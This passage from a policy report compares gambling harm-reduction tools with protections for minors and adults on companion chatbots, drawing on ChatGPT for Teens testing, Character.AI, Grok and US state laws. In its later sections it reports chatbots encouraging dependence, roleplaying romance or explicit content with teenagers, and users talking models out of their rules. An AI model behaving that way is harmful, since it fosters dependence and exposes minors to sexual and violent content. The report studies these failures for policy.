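The trend in Wales is less encouraging. Public Health Wales' *More than one in five year 11 boys in Wales report gambling* (2026) describes a separate school survey of gambling spending in the previous seven days. Among boys aged 15 and 16, the share who had spent money on gambling rose from 18.2% in 2023 to 21.4% in 2025, while the figure for girls was 6.5%, according to Nation.Cymru's *More than one in five Year 11 boys in Wales report gambling* (2026). A rise among older boys is easy to miss in an average for everyone aged 11 to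 17.

### Self-exclusion

Gamstop is a free register for people who want to stop gambling online. They enter their personal details and choose to exclude themselves for six months, one year or five years. Every online gambling company with a British licence must refuse them for that period, and they can't end it early. Gamstop (2026) counted 614,738 people on the register in July, over half of them for five years. Under-25s accounted for nearly a third of self-exclusions and were the most likely to choose six months.

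In an early evaluation for Gamstop, 82% of users said they had stopped gambling or cut down since registering. According to Gamstop, a second evaluation, by the polling company Ipsos in 2024, found that 78% thought the scheme delivered what they had hoped for. Neither figure comes from a comparison with similar gamblers who did not register, and people tend to register when things are going badly. Gamstop's data show registrations dipping while England play in a World Cup and rising afterwards, especially on the next working day. Some people who registered would have cut down anyway, but the scheme probably has some effect because it blocks them from every licensed site at once, at their own request.

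Gamblers can add other barriers. Most British banks let customers block card payments to gambling companies, which are identified by a merchant category code, and typically make them wait 48 or 72 hours after switching the block off. Software can also block gambling sites on a phone or computer. GamCare's *TalkBanStop Evaluation Report* (2026) concludes that combining self-exclusion, blocking software and counselling is working, but its evidence on behaviour is again based on users' perceptions.

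### Deposit limits

A deposit limit caps how much a customer can pay into a gambling account in a day, week or month. The best evidence on these limits comes from an online gambling company in the Åland Islands, a self-governing region of Finland. In *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity*, Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring (2019) followed 4,328 new customers who mainly played slots. The company had randomly assigned each customer either to be prompted at one of three moments to set a limit or to receive no prompt.

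| When the customer saw the prompt | Customers | Set a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1,065 | 6.5% |
| While registering | 1,098 | 45.0% |
| Before the first deposit | 1,110 | 38.8% |
| After the first deposit | 1,055 | 21.9% |

The prompts were very effective at getting people to set limits, but they had no detectable effect on losses over 90 days. About as many people lost money with a prompt as without one, and they lost about as much. The results were similar for the most active tenth of customers, but that group had only about 430 people, so the researchers could have missed a moderate effect.

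There are several likely reasons. Customers chose their own limits, and roughly a third of those who set one later raised or removed it. More than a quarter of customers never came back after their first day, so they had no later gambling for a limit to reduce. Customers who reached a limit could also open an account with another company.

British trials have tested different ways of asking gamblers to set deposit limits. The Behavioural Insights Team, a company that applies psychology to public policy, invited 45,000 customers of the bookmaker bet365 to set a deposit limit, and 1,731 did. Some chose from the usual menu, which includes very large sums, while others chose from a menu of lower amounts or typed a figure into an empty box. The two redesigns led people to set limits about 45% lower. Customers who used the empty box then deposited an average of £361 over 30 days, compared with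 £446 for those who used the usual menu, but with so few people the difference was not statistically significant.

Two later trials were less promising:

- The Behavioural Insights Team (2021) tested "commitment devices", which are meant to help people stick to their intentions. They made no significant difference to deposits and seemed to put people off setting a limit at all. One version was a pop-up that asked customers to advise another gambler who was setting a limit, according to Focus Gaming News' *GambleAware study finds safer gambling tools backfire*.
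- For the Behavioural Insights Team's *Financial institutions as harm reducers* (2026), Danske Bank sent messages about its gambling blocks and spending limits to some of 9,701 customers who gambled at least £150 a month. Of those who received a message, 64% opened it. About 1% of customers then set up a block or limit, whether or not they had received a message.

Voluntary limits also fail when people set them very high. According to the Behavioural Insights Team, about one in five gambling accounts has a limit, and more than a third of those limits are above £50,000. Mandatory default limits gave better results in the team's online experiment, though its conditions differed considerably from those of a live betting account. Britain has so far kept limits voluntary, but since 30 September 2026 operators have had to offer a limit on gross deposits, the total a customer pays in without subtracting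 withdrawals (Focus Gaming News' *British gambling operators granted more time to prepare for new deposit limit*).

During the pandemic, Sweden temporarily imposed a compulsory cap on online casino deposits of 5,000 kronor a week for everybody. Compulsion deals with low uptake, but a gambler could get around the cap by opening accounts with several companies. *Effects of a National Preventive Intervention Against Potential COVID-19–Related Gambling Problems* asked gamblers whether they had gambled more or less since the cap, including with other operators. Their answers can't establish whether the cap worked, because people are poor judges of what they would otherwise have done.

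A compulsory cap also has to be low enough to have an effect. In *Virtual harm reduction efforts for Internet gambling*, Broda, LaPlante and colleagues (2008) studied limits that the betting company bwin imposed on its customers. Only 160 of 47,000 customers exceeded the limits in two years, and those 160 gambled slightly less wisely afterwards.

### Financial checks and signs of harm

In July 2026 the Gambling Commission decided to go ahead with financial risk assessments (Rhodes, 2026, *Financial risk assessments update*). When a customer's spending crosses a threshold, the gambling company will ask a credit reference agency whether the customer's records show signs of financial trouble. At first, only the largest online operators will have to do this, and for most of them the threshold will be £5,000 of net deposits in 24 hours, which fewer than 0.5% of customers exceed (Wiggin, *Financial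 risk assessments to be introduced in stages*).

SoloAzar's *UK Gambling Commission to roll out financial risk assessments in phases* reports that companies in the pilot could automatically assess 97% of customers above the thresholds. This shows that the checks are practical, but not that they identify the right people or reduce harm. The industry's trade body objects that the credit results were inconsistent (Irwin Mitchell's *Gambling Commission to Introduce Financial Risk Assessments for High-Spending Customers*). The first threshold is also so high that somebody could deposit £4,900 every day without reaching it, even though much smaller deposits would ruin most people.

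Gambling companies must also watch for behavioural markers of harm, such as rising deposits, very long sessions or play in the middle of the night. They are supposed to respond in proportion, from sending a message or phoning the customer to closing the account. The Åland trial offers some support for treating a raised or removed limit as a marker, because customers who made those changes lost at least roughly twice as much as those who never set a limit. But identifying heavy gamblers doesn't settle how a company should respond, and the same trial shows that an obvious response, prompting people to set a limit, may achieve nothing.

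Limiting companies' direct marketing seems to have helped gamblers more than any of the tools for self-control. *Direct gambling marketing, direct harm* (2026) reports a randomised trial of opting out of bookmakers' direct marketing. People who opted out made fewer bets, spent less and reported 67% fewer short-term harms than the control group. The trial included only 227 regular Australian bettors and lasted two weeks, according to the University of Bristol's *Study shows bombarding gamblers with offers greatly increases betting and gambling harm*. The participants also reported the harms themselves, and those who opted out knew that they had.

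### Lower stakes for young adults

Great Britain segments adults by age in its stake limits for online slots. Since spring 2025, the maximum has been £5 a spin for people aged 25 and over and £2 for those aged 18 to 24. The government argued that young adults were at greater risk.

A lower stake slows losses. British rules require at least 2.5 seconds between spins, so a player can make at most 1,440 an hour. If a game keeps 5% of stakes on average (an illustrative figure), a player spinning at that rate would lose about £360 an hour at £5 a spin and £144 at £2. Researchers with access to companies' records could test the rule quite well by comparing customers just under 25 with those just over it, who differ very little apart from the limit.

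Gambling companies can apply the rule at almost no extra cost because they already have every customer's date of birth. A roleplay company that relies on face scans can't, because the scans only estimate age. With the illustrative 3-year spread used earlier, the software would estimate that 16% of 22-year-olds were 25 or over, and they would get the less protected version.

### Gambling without a licence

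None of these tools applies on an unlicensed site, and some of these sites advertise that. SBC News' *Gamstop finds nearly one-tenth of self-excluded gamblers use black market* (2025) describes sites that call themselves "non-Gamstop casinos" to attract people who have excluded themselves.

Estimates of the problem can look very inconsistent. Gamstop reported that 8% of the more than 4,600 users in the Ipsos evaluation said they had used unlicensed sites, and it urged people to keep the issue in perspective. A Journal of Cyber Policy press release has the much more alarming title *GAMSTOP Users and Underage Players Produce Nearly All Revenue for Illegal Gambling*. It quotes the Campaign for Fairer Gambling, which wants tighter regulation.

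Both figures could be true, because one is a share of self-excluded people and the other is a share of illegal companies' revenue. If 8% of everyone on the register used unlicensed sites, that would be about 49,000 people, who could account for a large part of a small illegal market. But both figures are uncertain, because people may not admit to gambling after excluding themselves, and illegal companies don't publish accounts, so estimates of their revenue depend heavily on modelling.

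Licensed gambling companies often warn that stricter rules will drive customers to illegal sites. That warning is weaker if illegal sites make most of their money from people who can't use legal ones, because ordinary customers then have less reason to leave. The House of Lords committee considered the risk of customers moving to illegal sites and still recommended a complete ban on gambling advertising.

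### Adapting the tools to roleplay chatbots

No published trial appears to have tested self-exclusion, user-set limits or markers of harm on a companion chatbot, so the gambling evidence is only a guide to what is worth trying.

The best place to start is with messages that bring users back. A roleplay company could stop sending notifications in which a character says it misses the user or continues a scene, or at least leave them off unless the user turns them on. Neither change requires personal data or a judgement about who is vulnerable.

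For AI companions, time limits are a closer match for gambling's deposit limits than spending limits are. A subscriber who pays £10 a month can talk to a companion for seven hours a day at no extra charge, so a spending cap helps only where the company sells extra messages, gifts or outfits. The gambling trials suggest that a company should do more than add a limit to the settings menu. It could start every account with a default of, say, two hours a day, let users lower it at once, and make them wait a week to raise it. The Åland company already made customers wait seven days to raise their deposit limits.

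**Breaks** might work better in a story than on a betting site. A betting site can only interrupt with a notice, which people soon learn to dismiss, whereas a roleplay company can have the character finish the scene and say goodnight. The character should certainly not plead with the user to stay. A tender goodnight might strengthen the user's attachment, though, so the company would have to test it against a plain notice.

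**Self-exclusion** is simple to offer on a single service. The company locks the account for six months and refuses to unlock it early. It also has to decide whether to keep the AI character and the old conversations. Deleting them might deter people from signing up for the lock, but keeping them gives users a reason to return.

Self-exclusion across services is much harder. Gamstop works because licensed gambling companies know who their customers are and can look them up. With the most private age checks, a service learns only that someone is over 18, which is not enough to find them on a register. A shared register for chatbots would therefore require users to give up some of that privacy, and it would create a list of people who consider themselves dependent on AI lovers. A register of email addresses would be less intrusive, but people could easily evade it with a new address. Banks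 couldn't block payments to roleplay chatbots as they do for gambling, because these chatbots have no merchant category code of their own.

To detect **escalating use**, a company can start with usage patterns rather than what people write. It can see that someone's sessions have grown from one hour to five, that they now end at 4 am, or that the person has switched off every limit. But most people with such a pattern might be fine. Suppose 3% of 100,000 adult users are dependent, and software correctly flags 80% of them but also flags 10% of everyone else. It would flag 2,400 dependent users and 9,700 others, so only about one in five flags would be correct.

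**A duty to intervene** should therefore begin with something that does little harm when the software is wrong, such as asking how the user is sleeping or offering to set a limit. Unlike a casino, a chatbot company can also change the product for one person. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, adults became less attached to versions of a chatbot that did not seek a relationship. Gradually making a companion less clingy might help a dependent user without locking them out, although doing so secretly would be manipulative and a sudden change could be distressing. Someone who talks about suicide needs a quicker response, however little they use the service.

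A company with many users could test most of this cheaply. It could randomly assign new adult users a default time limit or no limit, then compare their sleep, loneliness and dependence after three months. About 1,600 people in each group would need to complete the final survey for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a small effect of a tenth of a standard deviation. The survey should also ask about time spent on other chatbots, because a user who had moved to one would look like a success in the company's own records.

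### Where the comparison with gambling fails

A gambling company knows exactly how much each customer has lost. Losses are an imperfect measure of harm, since a rich person can afford losses that would bankrupt someone else, but a credit check can help with that. Nobody has an equivalent record for emotional dependence. Usage figures can't fill the gap, because five hours a day with an AI companion might be the best part of a housebound person's day or the reason a student has stopped seeing her friends.

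To tell those two people apart, a company would probably have to ask them or analyse their conversations. A betting history is sensitive, but a year of intimate conversations with a fictional husband is much more so. Users might also stop mentioning loneliness if they knew it could trigger an intervention, and those most in need of help might be the first to do so.

Commercial incentives also differ, which may make heavy users easier to protect on chatbots than in gambling. The Lords committee found that the gambling industry relies particularly on a small proportion of higher-spending customers, so it loses a lot of revenue by protecting them. A chatbot company with a flat subscription pays for the computing behind every message, so its heaviest users may be its least profitable. This gives it a financial reason to welcome time limits, provided that people keep subscribing. A company that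 sells advertising or charges by the message has the opposite incentive.

British gambling companies follow these rules because they need a licence to operate, and the regulator can suspend or revoke it, which threatens the whole business. A roleplay company generally needs no licence, so a regulator has to rely on fines and court orders, which have worked slowly against pornography sites. App stores and card companies could cut off a service more quickly, but they answer to their shareholders and have no duty to check whether a chatbot lets its users take a break.

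## What happened when chatbot companies separated minors from adults?

Since late 2025, several chatbot companies have started to treat minors and adults differently, although, unlike British gambling companies, they usually don't know each customer's date of birth. The most detailed evidence on how well this works comes from ChatGPT, because outside testers examined it before and after it got a teen version.

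### How a company runs two versions

A company that offers two versions rarely builds two chatbots. It puts an age label on each account, and the label decides how the rest of the system treats the user. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens*, reported that OpenAI gives its teen version to anyone who says they are 13 to 17, and to anyone its age prediction system estimates to be under 18. Once an account has the label "minor", the company can change several things:

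- **Instructions.** The company can give the model text that the user doesn't see, such as a rule against romantic language. This is cheap, but in a long roleplay the rule is a small part of what the model is working from, and a persistent user may talk it into something else.
- **Filters.** A separate program, called a classifier, scores the user's messages or the model's replies and blocks those that seem too sexual or violent. The company can set a stricter cut-off for minors. A filter still works when the model ignores its instructions, but it can miss a line that looks innocent out of context.
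- **Training.** The company can train its model on examples of how to answer teenagers, or run a separate model that refuses erotica to everybody. A separate model is probably harder to talk round, but the company has to test and update it alongside the adult one.
- **Features.** The company can hide some characters, switch off voice calls, add reminders to take a break or send alerts to a parent.

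ChatGPT's teen version uses most of these. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes it as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features rather than a separate app or model. OpenAI also used extra safety data to train its models to avoid romantic roleplay with teenagers, according to *GPT-5.6* (2026), its safety report on the models that ChatGPT began using that August.

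### A wrong label, or the wrong behaviour

Segmentation can fail to protect a child in two ways. The system may classify a 15-year-old as an adult and give him the adult version, or it may classify him correctly but give him a teen version that is unsafe.

Suppose 1,000 minors use a chatbot in a given month. The system mislabels 10% of them, and the teen version fails 5% of the rest at least once. (Both figures are invented.)

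| What happens | Minors |
|---|---|
| Labelled as an adult, gets the adult version | 100 |
| Labelled as a minor, but the teen version fails | 45 |
| Labelled as a minor, and the teen version works | 855 |

In total, 145 of the 1,000 minors are exposed, or 14.5%. If *m* is the share of minors mislabelled and *f* is the share of correctly labelled minors whom the teen version fails, the total share exposed is *m* + (1 − *m*)*f*. A teen version that never failed would still leave 10% exposed, and perfect labelling would leave 5%. With these numbers, halving the labelling errors lowers the total to about 9.8%, while halving the teen version's failures lowers it only to about 12.3%.

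The 100 mislabelled minors have the adult version every day, whereas the 45 may see a single bad reply. The total also depends on what the 5% measures. If the teen version failed in 5% of *conversations*, and each child had 20 separate conversations in the month, 64% of the correctly labelled children would see at least one failure, and the total would be about 68%. A company that quotes a failure rate per message or per conversation can therefore make its teen version look far safer than it is for a child who uses it daily.

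### Character.AI shuts minors out

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that under-18s would lose open-ended chat with its characters by 25 November. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that they could initially chat for two hours a day, with the limit falling as the deadline approached. The company said it would offer teenagers other activities with the characters, such as making videos and stories. It also introduced an age-assurance system to sort users into age brackets.

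Character.AI said it was responding in part to regulators' questions about what teenagers might encounter in chats. It was also facing several lawsuits. In one, two Texas families alleged that a chatbot had told a child that killing his parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on his screen time.

The ban prevents one of the two kinds of failure, because a chatbot can't misbehave towards minors who have no access to it. In the example above, the 45 disappear and the 100 remain. The ban's success then depends on whether users' ages are labelled correctly. The British dating apps showed that a ban can achieve very little if the age check is weak. eSafety found no robust age check at Character.AI, though that finding may describe the company's practice before the ban.

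Nolan reported that Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the people suing Character.AI, called the ban a "good first step" but said the company had not explained how it would verify users' ages or protect their privacy. She added that it had not addressed what would happen to teenagers who had become dependent on a character and suddenly lost it.

A trial by Kirk and colleagues gives reason to take that last complaint seriously. Adults using a relationship-seeking chatbot were sadder each time a conversation ended, though they had used it for only a month. Some of Character.AI's teenagers had presumably been talking to the same character for much longer. Four weeks of shrinking limits is better than an overnight shutdown, but the most dependent users are also the most likely to look for a way back in or for another service.

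Jain also pointed out that the features that make children dependent do the same to adults, and that the ban leaves those features in place for everyone over 18. Even a perfectly accurate age check would not resolve this objection.

Meta took the less drastic step of letting parents decide. Reuters had obtained internal guidelines that allowed Meta's chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta said the examples in them were inaccurate and that it had removed them. According to Nolan, Meta then announced controls that would let parents block all AI characters or particular ones, and see summaries of the topics their teenagers discussed. These controls help families who use them, but parents' low use of similar settings in games suggests that many won't.

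### OpenAI's adult mode

OpenAI has tightened its rules for teenagers but has not yet loosened them for adults, which it also wants to do. In October 2025, Altman announced erotica for "verified adults" and expected to introduce it that December. The company later narrowed the plan to text and postponed it repeatedly, and in September 2026 A Crítica reported that it still had no launch date.

Limiting the adult mode to text would remove some of the danger to third parties, because a user couldn't ask it for sexual pictures of his ex-girlfriend. The restriction would do nothing about emotional dependence, which comes mainly from the conversation.

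Reports of the delay point to the age check as one of the problems, which is plausible given the leaked 12% error rate. OpenAI could have required ID from every adult who wanted erotica instead of relying on its age predictions, but that would have meant asking ChatGPT users for passports to unlock a feature many would be embarrassed to request.

Meanwhile, OpenAI's chatbot still restricts erotica for adults. OpenAI reported in August that it runs an additional filter to keep graphic erotic content from reaching users. On difficult test prompts about prohibited sexual content, one of its new models, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave acceptable answers 91.4% of the time, compared with 97.0% for the model it replaced. The filter is meant to catch what GPT-5.6 Sol lets through.

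OpenAI's delay suggests that a permissive version for verified adults is harder to deliver than to announce, even for a company with more engineers and money than any roleplay start-up. The delay is not evidence that the age gate would fail, because nobody has been through it.

### Grok's permissive companions

xAI did not wait for a reliable age check before giving Grok its erotic companions, and Grok failed in both of the ways described above. A 14-year-old could get the adult label by typing a false birthday, or do without a label by using the website. Teenagers who gave their real age weren't safe either, because, as Common Sense Media found, the companions built for them became explicit with prolonged use. Whatever separated the two versions evidently wore away as the conversation went on. A separate teen model with no access to the adult characters might have prevented this.

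Mistaking a minor for an adult also does more damage on Grok than on ChatGPT, because ChatGPT still filters graphic erotica for adults, while Grok offers them a character designed to provide it. A more permissive adult version needs more accurate age checks, but xAI combined one of the most permissive versions with one of the weakest checks.

Common Sense Media's *Youth AI Safety Institute* lists Grok as "Unacceptable", its worst rating. ChatGPT later received the same rating for under-18s, although it refused sexual roleplay in the organisation's tests. The ratings depend on the most serious harms testers find and how likely those harms are, not on an average, so two products with the same rating can have very different faults.

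### ChatGPT for Teens and how it was tested

OpenAI began rolling out ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. Its rules go beyond explicit content. The chatbot shouldn't call itself a teenager's friend, imply that it has a body or feelings, or take part in first-person sexual or violent roleplay, even if the scene isn't graphic. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, written for Common Sense Media on launch day, Torney and Radesky supported the idea of separate versions for minors and asked how well OpenAI could detect teenagers who gave a false age or used ChatGPT without logging in.

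Common Sense Media had tested ChatGPT in July and early August on accounts registered to teenagers. After the launch, it ran the same prompts on new accounts until 28 September. Testers sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after. Most accounts gave an age between 13 and 17, and some of these were linked to a parent's account. Several others gave an age of 19 to test whether OpenAI would notice a teenager who had lied. Child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance which mental health prompts called for a referral to help.

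The before-and-after design is a strength, but it can't isolate the effect of the teen version. OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's everyday model on 6 August, during the first round of tests, so some of the differences may come from the new model. The testers acknowledge that model changes could have affected their comparison. They did not test voice mode or image generation, and all worked from the San Francisco Bay Area.

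### The 13-year-old with an adult account

None of the accounts registered as 19-year-olds moved to the teen version, even though the testers using them posed as young teenagers. Over seven days, the testers sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, during and after school hours. They wrote about puberty, locker combinations, middle-school homework and needing a lift from their parents.

The testers then wrote that they were 13. Fowler (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that ChatGPT took this into account in its answers, one of which began, "At 13, people can also be at wildly different stages of growing." The accounts stayed in the adult version, and ChatGPT never asked any tester to verify their age.

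A handful of accounts is too few to estimate an error rate, but this result is hard to reconcile with the leaked 12%. If that rate had applied independently to each account, the chance of even three accounts all keeping the adult label would have been under 0.2%. OpenAI's system may need longer than a week, or it may rely heavily on signals that the testers couldn't imitate, such as the age of the account. Either explanation would mean that a child who lies at sign-up can use the adult version for at least a week, and that the error rate for new accounts is much higher than the average for all minors.

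Altman had promised that OpenAI would default to the under-18 version when it was unsure of a user's age, so a user who says she is 13 should get that version.

What a user says in conversation seems to have little effect on their age label, and not only in ChatGPT. A month before Character.AI's ban took effect, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that a character based on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein kept flirting with a reporter after she said she was a child. The obvious fix is for a clear statement of age to trigger a check or a temporary move to the teen version. This would be harder on a roleplay service, where an adult might write "I'm 13" while playing a young wizard. The company would need to ask whether the user was speaking in character, and it should stop a sexual scene whatever the answer.

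### Did the teen version behave?

ChatGPT's protections worked on explicit content. In Common Sense Media's tests, ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual roleplay, both before and after the launch. This is a considerable success, since most people mean this protection when they talk about keeping minors away from adult chatbots.

The filter was much less reliable when the romance was implied. ChatGPT refused when a tester wrote "I want to kiss you", but answered as a partner when one asked "Are you cheating on me?" The filter apparently recognised romantic vocabulary better than romantic situations. In one test of a violent scene, ChatGPT wrote that it wouldn't roleplay someone threatening to harm themselves with a gun, then began narrating the scene in the next sentence.

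The testers also sent 168 prompts about friendship, feelings and everyday life from accounts for 13- and 17-year-olds. The replies were mostly the same as before the launch, sometimes nearly word for word. When a tester wrote that her friends thought she talked to ChatGPT too much, the reply included "You don't have to stop talking to me." When another tester confessed to a crush, ChatGPT told her that it couldn't return her feelings and offered to keep chatting "in a friendly way".

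Some of Common Sense Media's criticisms are a bit severe. It counts "I understand" and "that sounds upsetting" as implying that the chatbot has feelings, but a chatbot that avoided all such phrases might seem cold to a distressed 14-year-old. Reassuring a teenager who has just described possible overuse is a clear failure, though, and OpenAI itself instructs the model not to encourage dependence. ChatGPT reliably suggested telling a trusted adult when the testers described a risk from another person, such as an aggressive brother, but rarely did so when the risk was the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT.

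The testers saw only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in single chats of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions of almost 400 prompts spread over several chats, so the reminders seem to depend on the length of one chat rather than the teenager's total time in the app. Such reminders would be nearly useless on a roleplay service, because a user would reset the count by starting a new scene.

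*OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026) quotes Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media as saying that the new version "isn't actually acting that differently" from the old one. The testers also detected no difference in how ChatGPT treated 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds. Using one set of rules for ages 13 to 17 avoids the errors that Roblox makes with narrow age bands, but the rules will be too strict for some users or too loose for others.

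### Crises and alerts to parents

Of 390 mental health prompts, the psychiatrists judged that 201 called for a referral. Common Sense Media compared the replies on accounts aged 13 and linked to a parent:

| The reply included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any hotline, professional or general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
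| Encouragement to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The drop from 77% to 74% is small enough to be chance. The drop in hotline referrals is more worrying. After the launch, the share of ChatGPT's replies that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3% for the depression prompts and from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% for substance use. The clinicians thought that much of the advice was sound, and in some areas better than before. For example, ChatGPT refused to name a minimum calorie target for a 13-year-old with symptoms of an eating disorder and repeatedly told her to see a paediatrician.

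The effect on a teenager in trouble is the same whether the teen version or the new model caused the decline. After the launch, about a quarter of the replies that should have pointed to professional help didn't, even though OpenAI knew the accounts belonged to 13-year-olds.

OpenAI disputes the results on parental alerts and says it alerts a linked parent when it detects a serious risk, such as suicidal thoughts. The testers linked each of more than a dozen new accounts to a parent account, then held explicit conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders that lasted from under five minutes to an hour. No parent account received an alert. Four alerts arrived during the wider tests, all from accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. Common Sense Media concluded that alerts depend more on an account's history than on the severity of what a teenager writes.

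An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR (*ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, 2026) that the company had serious concerns about this method. He wrote that linked accounts take several hours to activate and that the testers hadn't waited long enough. Tom Siegel, who led the tests, replied that several of the accounts had been linked for longer than that and still produced no alerts.

OpenAI is right that a delay in activation could explain much of the pattern that the testers attributed to the accounts' history of use, because the accounts that produced alerts had been linked for weeks as well as used for weeks. Only the new accounts that had been linked for more than about three hours can separate the two explanations, and Common Sense Media doesn't say how many there were. The alerts clearly aren't dependable, since they failed on several accounts where they should have been active, but the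 reason they failed is much less certain. OpenAI added the waiting period to its help pages only after it had seen a draft of the findings, so before then, parents who linked an account during a crisis had no way of knowing that the alerts weren't working yet.

### OpenAI's own test scores

In August 2026 OpenAI began publishing scores for how its models handle difficult prompts under its rules for teenagers. A score of 1 means that every reply was acceptable. These are the scores for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant and for GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the two models that replaced it:

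| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Luna (August) |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.962 | 0.984 |
| Self-harm | 0.977 | 0.977 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.937 | 0.927 |
| Gore | 0.832 | 0.867 |
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous activities | 0.725 | 0.857 |
| Eating disorders | 0.635 | 0.810 |

The next generation reportedly did worse on sexual content. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on 7 October, reportedly puts GPT-6 Luna at 0.904, down from 0.984, which would mean the share of unacceptable replies rose sixfold, from 1.6% to 9.6%. OpenAI says another model in the same generation, GPT-6 Astra, applies its limits for under-18s more consistently than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

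OpenAI builds these tests from some of the hardest cases it has seen, including attempts to trick the model, and it runs its content tests without the filters used in the product. The scores therefore don't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use. If one in 1,000 conversations with teenagers were as hard as a test prompt, and the model never failed on the others, a fall in the score from 0.984 to 0.904 would raise failures from 16 to 96 per million conversations.

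A teenager who is trying to get explicit content, though, would routinely send hard prompts. If attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is 15% at a score of 0.984 and 64% at 0.904. Filters would stop some of these, but the figures per million still greatly understate how much the change matters for a persistent teenager.

The drop could also be partly noise. OpenAI said in August that none of the differences between its new and old models on the teen tests was statistically significant. That would include the rise from 0.635 to 0.810 on eating disorders, which implies fewer than about 50 prompts in that category if the prompts were independent. A drop from 0.984 to 0.904 needs more than about 60 prompts to be significant at the usual 5% level. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the number of prompts with each score.

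Even a perfect score would not show that minors mislabelled as adults are protected, because the tests begin by telling the model that the user is a minor. The adult-registered accounts in Common Sense Media's tests would not have benefited from these improvements. If the reported fall is real, a routine model update made the teen version worse at refusing sexual content even though the rules for teenagers stayed the same. A company with two versions therefore has to retest the teen version every time it changes the model.

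### Should everyone get the safer version?

Some critics think the protections in a teen version should apply to everybody. Elgan made this complaint in the title of his article, *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*. Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist who studies technology and brain development, told NPR that humanlike language in chatbots is "not OK for kids, probably not for adults as well". If chatbots can make adults dependent, as the trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests, it is odd to switch off the features responsible for 17-year-olds but not for 18-year-olds, or to protect only users the software correctly identifies as minors.

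A common default would also make labelling errors less harmful. Common Sense Media recommends that OpenAI treat anyone it hasn't verified as an adult as under-age. A 13-year-old who typed a false birthday would then get the teen rules until she passed a real check. (Common Sense Media goes further for known teenagers, and wants OpenAI to keep them off ChatGPT altogether until independent tests show that the protections work.)

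The answer to the critics, and the point of Altman's slogan, is that adults have a claim to choose. A 40-year-old who wants a flirtatious companion knows that it is software, breaks no law and may get real comfort from it. She could lose that comfort if every chatbot had to deny having feelings. Most societies protect adults' freedom to do other things that may be bad for them, such as gambling.

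Some protections could apply to everyone without an age check. Very few adults would miss anything if ChatGPT suggested a hotline when they were suicidal, reminded them to take a break, or stopped reassuring them that they needn't use it less. But removing romance and erotica takes away what some adults came for. A company could leave these off by default and let adults turn them on after an age check, so that only the people who want them have to prove their age.

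This compromise suits a general assistant like ChatGPT, which most people use for things other than romance. It would help a permissive roleplay company much less, because most of its adult customers would turn romance on immediately, and the company would still have to decide how to protect them.

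## What do the new chatbot laws require?

By September 2026, 12 US states had passed laws on companion chatbots. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reported that the laws of New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect and that the other nine would take effect in 2027. California and New York have since passed second, stricter laws.

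The laws differ mainly in what triggers a company's duty to protect minors and what it must do to satisfy that duty.

| Law | What triggers the duty | What satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the 12 states | The company knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor | Reasonable protections for that user |
| Colorado and Georgia | Offering the chatbot to the public (in Georgia, only in proportion to the risk of sexual content) | A reasonable estimate of users' ages, and protections for the minors it finds |
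| California's second law | Offering a companion chatbot to anyone in the state | An age check, or minors' protections for everyone |
| New York's second law | Offering a chatbot with any of 12 "unsafe" features | An age check, or removing the features |
| Connecticut | Offering a chatbot that could foreseeably do any of several listed harmful things | Keeping it from minors |

A hypothetical roleplay service allows explicit romance and violence. Its only age check is asking new users for their date of birth. In each state, it has 10,000 users under 18, of whom 3,000 gave their real age and 7,000 claimed to be adults.

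### Knowing a user's age, or having to find out

Under the most common model, the service must protect the 3,000. According to Tobey and colleagues, it must generally take reasonable measures to block sexual content, emotional manipulation and rewards for constant use, and give parents some controls.

Its duty to the other 7,000 depends on what counts as "reason to know". A girl who tells her AI boyfriend about her fifteenth birthday party has probably given the company reason to know she is a minor. But the company will notice only if it looks. Each minor it finds brings new obligations, so the rule gives it an incentive to learn as little as possible about its users.

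Colorado and Georgia try to fix this by requiring companies to use "commercially reasonable" methods to estimate age. If the service's estimates were as accurate as ChatGPT's reportedly were in early 2026, it would still miss 840 of the 7,000 minors (12%), which is a lot but far fewer than nearly all of them.

Georgia requires an age estimate only where proportionate to the risk that users will reach features that can generate sexually explicit material. The hypothetical service would clearly have to comply, but a companion that plays a devoted boyfriend and keeps the roleplay nonsexual might not.

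### California's choice

California's governor signed Adam's Law on 10 September 2026. Under the law, a company must either determine each user's age or apply the protections for children to everyone (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, 2026).

The invented service is a romance app, so it couldn't operate under the second option. The company would have to take reasonable measures to stop its characters from expressing romantic interest, claiming to have emotions, encouraging emotional reliance or praising the user excessively. By default, the chatbot would also have no lasting memory of past conversations, send no push notifications, and limit users to an hour per session and two hours a day. The company could relax those defaults for someone it knew to be an adult, but the rule against romance would still apply. A company that offers a homework assistant might accept these terms to avoid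 checking users' ages.

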